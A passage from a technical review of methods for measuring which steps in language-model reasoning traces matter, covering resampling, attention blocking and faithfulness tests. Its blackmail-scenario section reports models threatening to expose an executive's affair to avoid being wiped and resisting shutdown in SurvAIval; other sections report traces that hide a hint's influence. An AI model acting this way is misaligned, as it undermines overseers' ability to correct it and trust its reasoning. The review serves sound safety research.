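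Another problem with the KL divergence is that it can never be negative, so chance differences push it upwards and don't cancel out over many steps. It averages about 0.01 for two sets of 100 rollouts from the same even split. If the filter for meaning leaves only 10 rollouts in one set, the average is roughly 0.055, more than the 0.02 for a real shift from 50% to 60%.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* uses 50 rollouts at each step. In the worst case, comparing two neighbouring steps can then detect only changes of about 28 points or more with 80% power. Detecting a 10-point change would take about 392 rollouts per step. The researchers instead pool neighbouring steps. They assume that the value stays level for a while and then jumps, and use an algorithm called PELT to divide the trace into level stretches. PELT finds the division that best fits the data, with a penalty for each extra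 jump. They set the penalty so that PELT splits at most 2% of simulated traces in which the value never changes. A stretch of 25 steps contains 1,250 rollouts, so the method can detect much smaller jumps.

They call a step consequential if it passes two further tests. The probability that the jump exceeds 0.1 must be at least 95%, and the data must be sufficient to locate the jump at a single step. Of the 17,310 jumps that PELT proposed, 10,061 passed the size test and 7,563 passed both. To check these results, they selected steps using half of the rollouts and tested them on the other half. Between 97% and 99% of the steps held up, compared with 10% to 36% of steps selected by comparing neighbouring points.

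Because the procedure is so strict, it misses many small jumps. In simulations, it found 96% of jumps of 0.3 but only about half of those of 0.15. When the value rose evenly over five steps, it wrongly attributed the rise to a single step 81% of the time. Up to 13% of the real traces showed signs of such a gradual rise or fall, and these traces were most common in the thinking model.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, studied the noise directly. They used 100 multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, resampling one at every token and the other, a reasoning model, at every sentence. They drew 200 continuations for each alternative token, and 1,000 for two of the questions. With that many samples, most of the fluctuation disappeared, leaving smooth curves with a few sharp forks. The error was almost exactly inversely proportional to the square root of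 the number of samples, as expected if the fluctuation comes from sampling alone. Halving the noise therefore takes four times as many samples.

Many of the small movements between large forks in the earlier token-level results were therefore probably noise, though large forks such as the one at "Mia" are too big to be. *Forking Paths* reported that 10 to 20 samples gave nearly the same number of change points as 30, but the smaller sets were subsets of the larger one and shared much of its noise.

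*Forking Fast* uses a remedy similar to the pooling described above. PELT first finds the forks. Between forks, each estimate also uses answers from neighbouring positions, with closer positions given more weight, so the curve can drift slowly as well as stay level. The method chooses its settings by testing how well part of the data predicts the rest. For the reasoning model, smoothed estimates from five samples per alternative were about as accurate as unsmoothed estimates from 25, and smoothed estimates from 30 were about as accurate as unsmoothed estimates from 93. At 100 samples, smoothing barely improved accuracy.

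Smoothing improved the estimates around moderate forks, but made them slightly worse than the raw data around the largest forks (shifts of at least 20 points between neighbouring positions), which matter most. Skipping positions also made the estimates around forks less accurate. When the researchers resampled the token-level model at every sixteenth token instead of every fourth, the error there more than doubled, from 0.067 to 0.159. The method's 90% uncertainty ranges were too narrow, containing the true value only 48% to 64% of the time. A sensible use would be to scan a trace with few rollouts, then run many more at the apparent forks.

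Another option is to predict importance without resampling every new trace. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that small probes can identify important sentences from the model's activations. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) does this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. It uses over 200,000 rollouts from four models to find the sentences that commit the model to agreement. Its probes detect these sentences with a balanced accuracy of 74% to 85%. Training such probes still requires resampled traces, and any errors in those traces carry over to the probes.

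### How rare consequential steps are

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* applies its procedure to three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models answered 180 mathematics problems ten times each with thinking mode off. The smallest model also answered some of the problems with thinking mode on, which makes it write a long trace. Each paragraph counts as one step.

Few steps were consequential, about 2% for the smallest model without thinking and about 0.5% with it. They were rare partly because of the threshold and the missed small jumps, and because a step the model always writes cannot qualify. Still, almost every response to hard competition problems contained at least one. Consequential steps were less common on easier problems, where the model was likely to reach the same answer whatever it wrote.

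The wording of a step may reveal little about its effect on the final answer. In one geometry trace, steps 220 and 305 both express doubt and begin with "Alternatively, maybe". In step 220, the model considered whether it had "made an error in the problem setup" and proposed to check again. This had no effect on the probability of its eventual answer. In step 305, it considered whether the error was "in the coordinate assignment for point A". It had given one coordinate the wrong sign, and that probability rose from about 52% to about 94%. Step 305 names a specific place to look, but a reader would have to know that the error was there to see why the step mattered. Language models did poorly when asked to pick out the consequential steps from the text.

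The kinds of step that were most often consequential only partly match Bogdan and colleagues' ranking. In correct responses, these were uncertainty management and self-checking without thinking, and active computation and uncertainty management with thinking. In incorrect responses, stating the final answer was most often consequential, especially without thinking, which suggests that the model sometimes gave a wrong answer at the end that its earlier steps had not led to. Bogdan and colleagues found final answers to be the least important category. The two studies differ in their models, units and baselines, and one reports average effects while the other counts how often an effect is large. Uncertainty management ranks high in both, so its importance is the most reliable of these findings.

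### Traces that succeed from the start

The researchers also use the values at successive steps to sort whole traces into six patterns. They call a step "high" if rollouts from it are clearly more likely than not to give the correct answer, which with 50 rollouts means at least 32 successes. A trace may be high throughout, never be high, climb gradually, climb suddenly (with one step making up at least half of the rise), dip and recover, or reach a high value and then lose it.

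Thinking mode raised the share of traces that were high throughout from 24% to 61% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Without thinking, the share rose from 25% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest. Nearly all of these gains came from traces that would otherwise never have been high, rather than from more frequent recoveries partway through. The researchers conclude that thinking and scale help because more problems are effectively solved before the response begins.

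That conclusion goes further than the data. The value at the first step is the success rate of complete rollouts, which include all the reasoning still to come. A model that always begins with "20 bits", converts the number to decimal and corrects itself to 19 would have a value close to 1 before it wrote a word, even though it had not solved anything yet and a forced answer at that point might well be 20. The rise from 24% to 61% shows that with thinking mode the model succeeds more reliably and depends less on any one step. Forced answers from the same starting points would show how often it already has the answer. The 61% figure is also probably somewhat too high, because the study left out thinking traces of more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total, and very long traces tend to come from problems that the model finds hard.

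Wrong answers develop differently. The researchers tracked the probability of the wrong answer the model eventually gave. Without thinking, this probability was high from the start in only 1% to 3% of incorrect responses, climbed suddenly in 48% to 56%, and climbed gradually in 39% to 46%. With thinking, it was high from the start in 12%, climbed suddenly in 24%, and climbed gradually in 59%. Many of the thinking model's mistakes may therefore not come from any single step.

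The prompt can also determine the answer before the reasoning begins. The researchers gave the smallest model, with thinking on, 100 stories from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had overwhelmingly judged that the writer was in the wrong. When the prompt added that an expert disagreed, the number of answers that sided with the writer rose from 37 to 95, and the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. In one example, the probability of the final answer stayed near 100% from the first step to the last.

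A flat line of this kind has two possible explanations. The model may settle on the expert's answer at once and write reasons that have no effect, or it may reach that answer through its reasons in every rollout, with different reasons leading to the same answer. Resampling one step at a time produces a flat line in both cases. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to keep a reason out of the trace altogether.

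## Do the reasons a model states drive what it does?

If researchers delete a stated reason from a trace, the model can write much the same thing a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore remove the idea each time it returns. They apply this method to traces in which models decide to blackmail someone. They use related methods to study influences that the trace never mentions, such as a hint in the prompt or the name on a résumé.

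### Removing an idea for good

The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the trace just before the target sentence and let the model write a new continuation.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is closest in meaning to the target, measured by cosine similarity.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, cut the new trace just before that sentence and let the model continue from there.
4. Repeat until a continuation contains no close match, or until the number of attempts reaches a limit.

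A sentence's resilience is the number of times its idea comes back after we delete it. For example, if we delete the plan to convert the base-16 number to decimal, the model might discuss the leading zero and then propose the conversion anyway. Counterfactual importance would count this rollout as one without the plan, so it would understate the plan's importance.

Macar and colleagues define a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, to avoid this:

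importance++(Sᵢ) = D( p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) )

Tⱼ is the sentence at position *j* of the new trace. A rollout counts only if nothing similar to Sᵢ appears after the cut. The selected rollouts may also differ from the rest in other respects.

### Self-preservation and blackmail

The blackmail scenario comes from Lynch and colleagues (2025). The prompt casts the model as Alex, an AI system that handles email at a consulting firm. The emails reveal that the company will wipe Alex in seven minutes, that only the new technology chief, Kyle Johnson, can stop this, and that Johnson is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair, and their traces contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival."

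Macar and colleagues studied four models (two Qwen models, a Llama model adapted by Nvidia, and DeepSeek-R1). They took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each model and generated 100 rollouts for each sentence. They used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the outcomes into six kinds, from acceptance to explicit blackmail, and to label the sentences with categories such as situation assessment, leverage identification ("Kyle has personal vulnerabilities"), plan generation and self-preservation.

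With the basic measure, all categories looked about equally important. With the stricter one, plan generation stood out, while self-preservation had a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. That is equivalent to shifting an even split between two outcomes by 2 to 4 percentage points, and chance alone typically produces a larger divergence between two sets of 100 rollouts. Self-preservation sentences were also the least resilient in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Inserting such sentences at various points in the trace barely changed the blackmail rate. Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements are mostly rationalisations, and that the decision comes from recognising the leverage and forming a plan.

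Plans score high partly because of how the score is measured. A rollout that contains nothing like "send Kyle an email threatening to expose his affair" will rarely end in blackmail, because that sentence already describes the outcome. The score shows that the model usually writes its decision down before acting on it, but does little to explain why the model made that decision.

The result for self-preservation is more convincing. The score is close to zero, even though selecting rollouts without talk of survival would inflate it if models that talk about survival were generally more inclined to blackmail. The labelling rules also made a score near zero less likely, because they counted a plan that emphasised survival as self-preservation.

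However, the experiment removed statements about the threat but left the threat itself in the prompt. Every rollout began with the same emails about the wipe and an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to pursue its goals. A model could respond to these without writing that it wants to survive. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and add that the model's internal representations may differ from its text.

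In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the threat to 15 models. They gave the models tools and had a simulated person ask them to make decisions about themselves, such as whether to accept a shutdown or hand their work to a replacement. In 26.4% of episodes, the model acted to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. Such behaviour blocked the desired outcome in 24% of episodes when the model faced deletion and 12% when it faced a restriction. The threat can therefore affect what a model does, at least in these scenarios, even if statements about the threat do not.

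### Why inserted sentences can understate influence

An older way to test a reason is to write a sentence by hand, insert it into the trace and see whether the outcome changes. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy if the model would not plausibly have written the sentence at that point. For an on-policy edit, they sample many next sentences from the model and choose one with the intended meaning.

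The experiment compared off-policy and on-policy sentences in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, mentioned consequences, proposed an alternative, called for a pause or questioned the approach. They were placed at the five most important positions in each trace. Off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the final decision. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and some types eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing entirely. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions.

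The researchers also examined the 128 characters on either side of each insertion. The table shows how often the model continued as if the inserted sentence weren't there and how often it changed its plan. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan. The last two columns come from a separate test on mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: new plan | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: new plan | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: new plan |
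|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled (on-policy) | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In one trace, the model had just noted that only Kyle could start the wipe. The researchers inserted "But I'm not sure", a general expression of doubt taken from another model, and the model went on to discuss which emails needed a reply. In another trace, the model was considering whether Kyle's lover might have his passcode. The resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", was an objection to that idea, and the model dropped the idea and considered writing to the board instead.

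The model's output depends only on the text before it, so the same words in the same place have the same effect whether a person typed them or the model sampled them. The advantage of on-policy resampling must therefore come from its wording, which fits what came before. An experimenter who inserts a vague doubt and sees no change might conclude that doubt has no influence on the decision, when a doubt about the actual plan would have changed it. Fit apparently depends on more than probability, since sentences written by an AI agent with access to the model's token probabilities were still less effective than resampled ones.

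The local effects are less clear than the effects on the final decision. In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences led to a new plan only slightly more often than handwritten ones. In mathematics, the model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often, but the resampled ones had the largest average effect on a five-point scale. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context; for example, "Let me check that sum" makes sense after almost any sum.

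### Influences the trace never mentions

None of these methods can remove a reason that isn't in the text, so researchers who study unstated influences usually add one to the prompt themselves. In an early example from 2023, summarised by Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues always put the correct answer option in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern even when it led to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern.

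The usual test now is to find cases where a hint in the prompt changes the model's answer and check whether the trace acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%.

More recent acknowledgement rates are often higher. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

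The definition matters a great deal. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion study, three classifiers gave rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% for the same cases. The lowest rate comes from a language model that judged whether the trace relied on the hint. The highest comes from a procedure that accepted any trace containing certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of models. The two differ most for hints that involve social pressure:

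| Hint | Judge of reliance | Keywords, then a panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly all the traces influenced by the professor hint passed the second test, but only about half passed the first. Many models apparently mention the professor without giving the professor's opinion as the reason for their answer.

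In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) reports that only 20.7% of traces from 11 models mentioned a hint. This figure includes trials in which the model ignored the hint, so it isn't comparable with rates that exclude them. When asked afterwards, the models reported noticing the hint 99.4% of the time. These answers are weak evidence, because in a separate test, models told to look for hints reported them in 68.2% of questions that contained none.

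A probe can detect a hint's influence without relying on the model's account. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained one on activations at the end of the hint to predict whether the hint would raise the probability of the suggested answer. When the probe predicted an influence, Llama 3.1 8B acknowledged the hint in 28.6% of cases and Gemma 2 9B in 23.1%. Traces may also credit a hint that had no influence. For Qwen3-8B, 12.7% of all traces credited the hint, but the probe found no influence in about 70% of those. Some of these may be the probe's mistakes, since the study's probes were right in 83% to 91% of held-out cases.

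### Moving a hinted trace to a prompt without the hint

As with the expert's opinion in the forum stories, the hint might determine the model's answer before it writes any reasons, so that the reasons make no difference. Macar and colleagues test this by moving the reasoning into a prompt without the hint. If the reasons make no difference, the model should give its usual answer.

They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model hints toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, and kept 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose the suggested answer more often, by over 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one trace that ended in this answer without mentioning the hint. They then cut the trace after each sentence, placed the text before the cut under the question without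 the hint, and generated 100 rollouts from each cut.

When the model didn't see the hint, it gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the hinted trace. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence caused most of it. The model also didn't immediately reject the reasoning, as it might have if the reasoning were obvious nonsense. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint slightly changes many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across all their traces, "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

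The experiment shows that the written reasoning can lead the model to the wrong answer even when the hint is gone. The gradual rise does not by itself show that the hint shaped that reasoning. The researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, and a trace written without a hint that reached the same wrong answer might produce a similar rise. Comparing the two would show how much the hint adds.

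### Bias in judging résumés

Researchers can use the same approach to study influences that nobody added as a test. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job, changing only the candidate's name to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They used eight résumés on which the model's decision varied from run to run. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason in this kind of task.

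For each résumé and type of name, they generated 500 traces and resampled once from every sentence. One rollout gives almost no information about the effect of a single sentence, so they grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé and measured the average change in the probability of an interview after a sentence from each cluster. This is the advantage described earlier, averaged over many traces.

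The sentence "But the question is whether to interview" raised the probability of an interview by 4.9 percentage points on one résumé, and a similar sentence raised it by 7.5 points on another. Macar and colleagues think these sentences remind the model that an interview is a lower bar than a job offer. Noting that a candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the probability by 5.9 points. Many other effects were small and hard to interpret. A sentence that only stated the candidate's name had effects ranging from −2.6 to +1.5 points. "So maybe he's overqualified" raised the probability by about one point on four résumés, although they list overqualification as a common reason for rejection.

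They then compared the traces for Black women and White men, the two groups whose interview rates differed most. Sentences that appeared more often for Black women also tended to have a more positive effect on the decision, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.25). In a separate regression, the presence of particular sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect, and the result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

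The 77.5% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it is based on which sentences appeared in a trace, not on resampling. A sentence can predict a decision without influencing it. In the paper's own example, "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a rejection 99% of the time but has almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning has already determined the answer. If the name makes the model lean towards an interview, and that leaning produces favourable sentences, the regression may overestimate the sentences' effect on the decision.

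### What an omission proves

Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful if it reports the model's hidden computation, so a trace that omits a decisive hint is unfaithful. They consider the omission especially serious when the trace gives a different explanation instead. In one of their examples, the prompt for a trigonometry problem included the hint that the answer was 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a derivation that arrived at 4, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find an intermediate value that would give that answer. The trace therefore omitted the hint and also presented a calculation that the model had not carried out as written.

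They also worry about how researchers use traces. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, published between April 2024 and June 2025, by how much each relied on traces as accounts of the model's reasoning. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or safety argument would fail if the traces were unfaithful. This was true of 14 of 35 papers in medicine, 14 of 37 in autonomous robotics, and 3 of 13 in law and finance.

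The overall figure is probably too high. A human annotator also labelled a random sample of 100 papers, and found that ten of those GPT-4o had classified as relying on faithful traces did not. If GPT-4o flagged papers in the sample at the same rate as in the full set, it flagged roughly 22, ten of them wrongly. The true share could then be nearer to one in eight, unless GPT-4o also missed some papers.

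Zaman and Srivastava define faithfulness as agreement between the text and the computation relevant to the decision. In their view, a trace that omits a hint may only be incomplete. If a model leaves out a hint because it is summarising, it should mention the hint in some of its other attempts. They therefore generated 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces giving the hinted answer would mention the hint. For the professor hint, this chance approached 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 traces, but stayed below 50% for two small Llama models. For hints in metadata, or hints that marked an option with black squares, it hardly rose for any of the three models as *k* increased.

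This only weakly supports their position. If each trace has an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. The other 90% of traces still omit it, and a user normally sees only one. By the researchers' own reasoning, the flat results for the other two hints point to real unfaithfulness. Their test for mentions was also poor. On 100 hand-labelled examples, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. However, their comparisons with other tests of faithfulness changed little when they excluded every trace containing words from the hint.

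Their mediation analysis is stronger. It splits the effect of a hint into a direct part and a part that passes through the trace. Let *x* be the question and *c* the trace the model writes for it, let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the versions with the hint, and let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose the probability is 20% without the hint, 35% when only the question contains it, and 45% when the original question is followed by the hinted trace. The direct effect is then 15 points and the indirect effect is 25. The professor hint had a clear indirect effect on the three small models in every task, even though the traces never mentioned it. The direct effect was usually larger for metadata hints, which reveal the answer outright, and the indirect effect was usually larger for black squares.

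The indirect effect uses the same exchange as Macar and colleagues' experiment, but with the complete trace. A complete trace may state its conclusion, which can convey the answer even if the reasons before it had no effect. Cutting the trace at every sentence gives better evidence that the reasons themselves matter. As an exception, the indirect effect was negative for Qwen3-32B with metadata hints, so the hinted trace made the hinted answer less likely.

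These results show that a trace can contribute to an answer while omitting an important influence. They do not show that the trace describes the computation correctly, which is how Zaman and Srivastava define faithfulness. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but maintain that any notable degree of it is dangerous. Both positions are compatible with the résumé experiment. The stated reasons probably affected some decisions, but someone checking a single trace for discrimination would find only remarks about seniority and skills. The researchers saw the bias when they compared hundreds of traces that differed only in the candidate's name.

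## Which earlier steps does a later step depend on?

A step can affect the rest of a trace without changing the final answer. It may lead the model to check its work, supply a number for a later calculation or raise a doubt that the model then resolves. To study these effects, researchers measure each step's influence on every later step and record it in a matrix, where the cell for steps *i* and *j* holds the influence of step *i* on step *j*. Only half of the matrix is used, because a step cannot influence earlier text, but a trace of 144 sentences still has 10,296 pairs.

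Bogdan and colleagues fill in this matrix by resampling and by blocking attention. They also use attention weights to look for sentences that many later ones draw on. Wei and colleagues at IBM Research delete pieces of the text instead.

### Does the later sentence still appear?

The resampling version reuses the two groups of rollouts behind counterfactual importance, one with sentence Sᵢ kept and one with it replaced. For a later sentence Sⱼ of the original trace, a program finds the most similar sentence in each rollout, and counts it as a match if the cosine similarity is at least 0.8. The influence of Sᵢ on Sⱼ is the difference between two proportions:

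importance(Sᵢ → Sⱼ) = P(match for Sⱼ | Sᵢ kept) − P(match for Sⱼ | Sᵢ replaced by a sentence with a different meaning)

The score is positive if Sᵢ makes the later sentence more likely and negative if Sᵢ makes it less likely. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix leaves out the filter for meaning and uses every rollout in the second group. That would pull the score towards zero whenever the model tends to write the same sentence again.

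Bogdan and colleagues illustrate the method with a trace about a 488-page book in which every page number appears once. The question is how many more 4s than 8s the printer needs. The trace arrives at 89, but the correct answer is 90, because the model counted 48 fours in the units place and there are 49. Some of the measured influences are easy to understand:

| Earlier sentence | Later sentence | Change in probability |
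|---|---|---|
| 12: plan to count the 4s in the units place | 16: "Starting with the 4's." | +0.39 |
| 39: adds up the 4s, including the wrong 48 | 83: proposes to recheck the hundreds place | −0.22 |
| 64: "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." | 65: proposes to go through each step again | +0.32 |
| 83: proposes to recheck the hundreds place | 90: the final answer | +0.41 |

Sentence 39 makes a later check less likely, perhaps because a tidy sum looks finished. When the model does check, it checks the hundreds place, where the count was right, and then gives its wrong answer.

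These scores measure total effects, which include effects that pass through other sentences. Sentence 63, which states the difference of 89, raises the probability of the check in sentence 83 by 0.23. It also raises the probability of the doubt in sentence 64, which raises the probability of sentence 83 by 0.25. Resampling doesn't show how much of sentence 63's influence on sentence 83 passes through sentence 64, so Bogdan and colleagues consider the method imprecise for mapping logical connections.

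Like counterfactual importance, the method assumes that similar sentence vectors mean similar content, and it needs enough rollouts. One of the examples Bogdan and colleagues list is an influence of 6 percentage points, which could be chance with groups of 100 rollouts. In a matrix with 10,000 cells, several hundred would differ from zero by more than two standard errors by chance. The large entries are credible, but a dense pattern of small ones needs more rollouts to support it.

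### Sentences that attract attention

Searching for influential sentences takes less computation with attention weights, because the model computes them anyway. Bogdan and colleagues average each head's weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences, giving one sentence-by-sentence matrix per head. They then average the attention each sentence receives from all sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread this attention fairly evenly, but some, which Bogdan and colleagues call receiver heads, concentrate it on a few sentences, which appear as vertical stripes in the matrix.

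They identify them by kurtosis, a measure of how far a distribution is dominated by extreme values. For *n* sentences with attention scores xᵢ, mean μ and standard deviation σ,

kurtosis = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / σ⁴.

If one sentence out of 100 receives extra attention and the other 99 receive equal amounts, the kurtosis is 98. If 20 sentences share the extra attention equally, the kurtosis is 3.25. Kurtosis doesn't depend on the size of the extra amount, so a high value shows that few sentences stand out but not by how much.

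Bogdan and colleagues computed each head's kurtosis separately on two halves of the problems. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.67, so concentrating attention is a fairly stable property of a head. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tend to attend to the same sentences (average r = 0.60), although randomly chosen heads agree nearly as well (r = 0.45). The high-kurtosis heads attend most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and little to calculations.

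The location and origin of receiver heads are less clear. Bogdan and colleagues found that they were more common in late layers of the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but saw no such trend in the 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz's five-day project on invented court cases, *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, found them mainly in layers 19 to 31 of the same Llama-based model. Reasoning training may also strengthen the pattern. The most attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention from receiver heads in the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model as in its base model, but the Llama-based model showed no such difference.

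Using these heads to find important sentences assumes that the model uses what it attends to. Bogdan and colleagues tested the heads themselves by switching them off on 32 problems and comparing the effect with switching off other heads in the same layers. The model solved 64.1% of the problems when intact. The results were:

| Heads switched off (of 1,920) | Receiver heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|
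| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Only the difference at 512 heads was reported as statistically significant (p = 0.02), and removing over a quarter of the heads does a lot of damage whichever heads are removed. The experiment suggests that receiver heads matter somewhat more than others, but it does not test whether the sentences they attend to matter.

A sentence's position also affects its score. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so sentences late in the trace share attention with more sentences. But they are also closer on average to the sentences that remain, and models attend more to nearby text. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that these effects invalidated their results, but their only correction is to ignore the nearest sentences.

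### Blocking attention to one sentence

To find out whether a later sentence needs an earlier one, Bogdan and colleagues stop the model from reading it:

1. Run the model over the finished trace and record its probabilities for the next token at every position.
2. Run it over the same text again, but stop every token after sentence *i* from attending to that sentence, in all layers and heads.
3. At each later token, compute the KL divergence between the original and the new probabilities.
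4. Take the logarithm of these divergences and average them over each later sentence.

The block is a small change to the attention mask, the table of which tokens may attend to which. *OBC-Prune* (2026), which uses the technique to decide which parts of a reasoning model to remove, gives the rule. If the sentence runs from token *a* to token *b*, the entry for a token *t* attending to an earlier token *t′* becomes 0 whenever a ≤ t′ ≤ b and t > b, and all other entries stay the same. The model generates no new text, so there is no sampling noise. One extra pass per sentence fills a whole row of the matrix.

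Bogdan and colleagues describe the result as a direct effect, in contrast to the total effect from resampling. It is direct in that it excludes influence through changes in the text. If sentence 12 influences sentence 20 by causing the model to write sentence 15, the measurement excludes that influence, because sentence 15 stays in place. But the tokens of sentence 15 can no longer attend to sentence 12 either, so their activations change, and sentence 20 attends to those activations. The measured effect therefore still includes influence that passes through the activations of intermediate sentences.

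Taking the logarithm in the last step can change which sentences rank as most affected. Suppose that blocking an earlier sentence changes one token of a ten-token sentence a lot (a divergence of 2) and the other nine hardly at all (0.001 each). The plain average is 0.20, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.002. A second sentence in which all ten tokens have a divergence of 0.01 scores 0.01 both ways, so it ranks below the first under the plain average but above it under the logarithmic one. The plain average seems the better choice, because in a sentence such as "so the number of bits is 19", one token may carry nearly all the information from earlier steps. According to Wei and colleagues, the published code omits the logarithm that the paper specifies.

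Bogdan and colleagues assume that token probabilities capture what a sentence means and that blocking attention doesn't push the model into abnormal behaviour. They acknowledge that the second assumption is doubtful, since the model wasn't trained with such gaps in attention. They therefore compared the matrix from blocking attention with the one from resampling, and found a modest positive correlation.

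A high score can also come from shared wording. JeaniceK and colleagues, who deleted sentences instead of blocking attention to them, found that the third sentence of a trace about a drug case had a marked effect on the nineteenth. Both sentences contain "The prosecution says" and mention the threshold, so attention heads that continue repeated phrases might explain the effect. When the researchers deleted facts from the indictment, the sentences that restated those facts changed most.

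Repetition can also hide a dependence. If the trace states a number twice, later steps can use either copy, so blocking one has little effect. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing a single step rarely affected whether the model could reach the answer, and attributed this to redundancy. JeaniceK and colleagues suggest masking a fact together with all its restatements, but did not have time to try it.

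*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) applied attention suppression to column addition, where the correct dependencies are known because each column needs the digit carried from the previous one. Dalton compared three successive training stages of Olmo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model: imitation of example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A unit's score was its largest average effect on any single later unit or on the answer.

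Units that applied a carry or split up a number scored higher after the two later stages than after imitation. Formatting and repetitions of the problem scored low throughout. Preference training increased the model's sensitivity to carries without a comparable gain in accuracy, so strong dependence on the relevant text does not guarantee that the model uses it well.

### AttriCoT: deleting one unit at a time

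AttriCoT, Wei and colleagues' method, needs only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens in a given text, not access to its attention. The user divides the prompt into units x₁, …, x_S and the output, including the final answer, into units y₁, …, y_T. Each output unit can then depend on parts of the question as well as on earlier steps.

For an output unit yₜ, let Lₜ be the average log probability of its tokens, given the text before it. AttriCoT models this number as a sum of contributions from the earlier units:

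Lₜ = γₜ + Σₛ αₛ,ₜ · I(xₛ) + Σ_τ<t β_τ,ₜ · I(y_τ) + uₜ

I(·) is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it has been deleted. The coefficients α and β are the importance scores, γₜ is a constant and uₜ stands for everything else. The method deletes each unit in turn, runs the model over the remaining text, records the probabilities of the later units, and estimates the coefficients by linear regression.

In the default setting, the regression has nothing to average. Suppose that *n* units precede yₜ. There are *n* scores and one constant to find, so *n* + 1 unknowns. The data consist of one value of Lₜ for the full text and one for each of the *n* deletions, since deleting a later unit cannot affect yₜ. With as many distinct equations as unknowns, and no penalty on large coefficients in the experiments, the fit is exact. The equation for the full text contains all the coefficients, and the equation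 without unit *i* contains all but one. Subtracting them leaves

score of unit i = Lₜ(full text) − Lₜ(text without unit i).

For example, if deleting a unit lowers the average log probability of the later step's tokens from −0.4 to −1.6, the unit's score is −0.4 − (−1.6) = 1.2. The typical probability of those tokens falls from 67% to 20%, a factor of e^1.2 ≈ 3.3. A negative score means deleting the unit makes the later step more probable.

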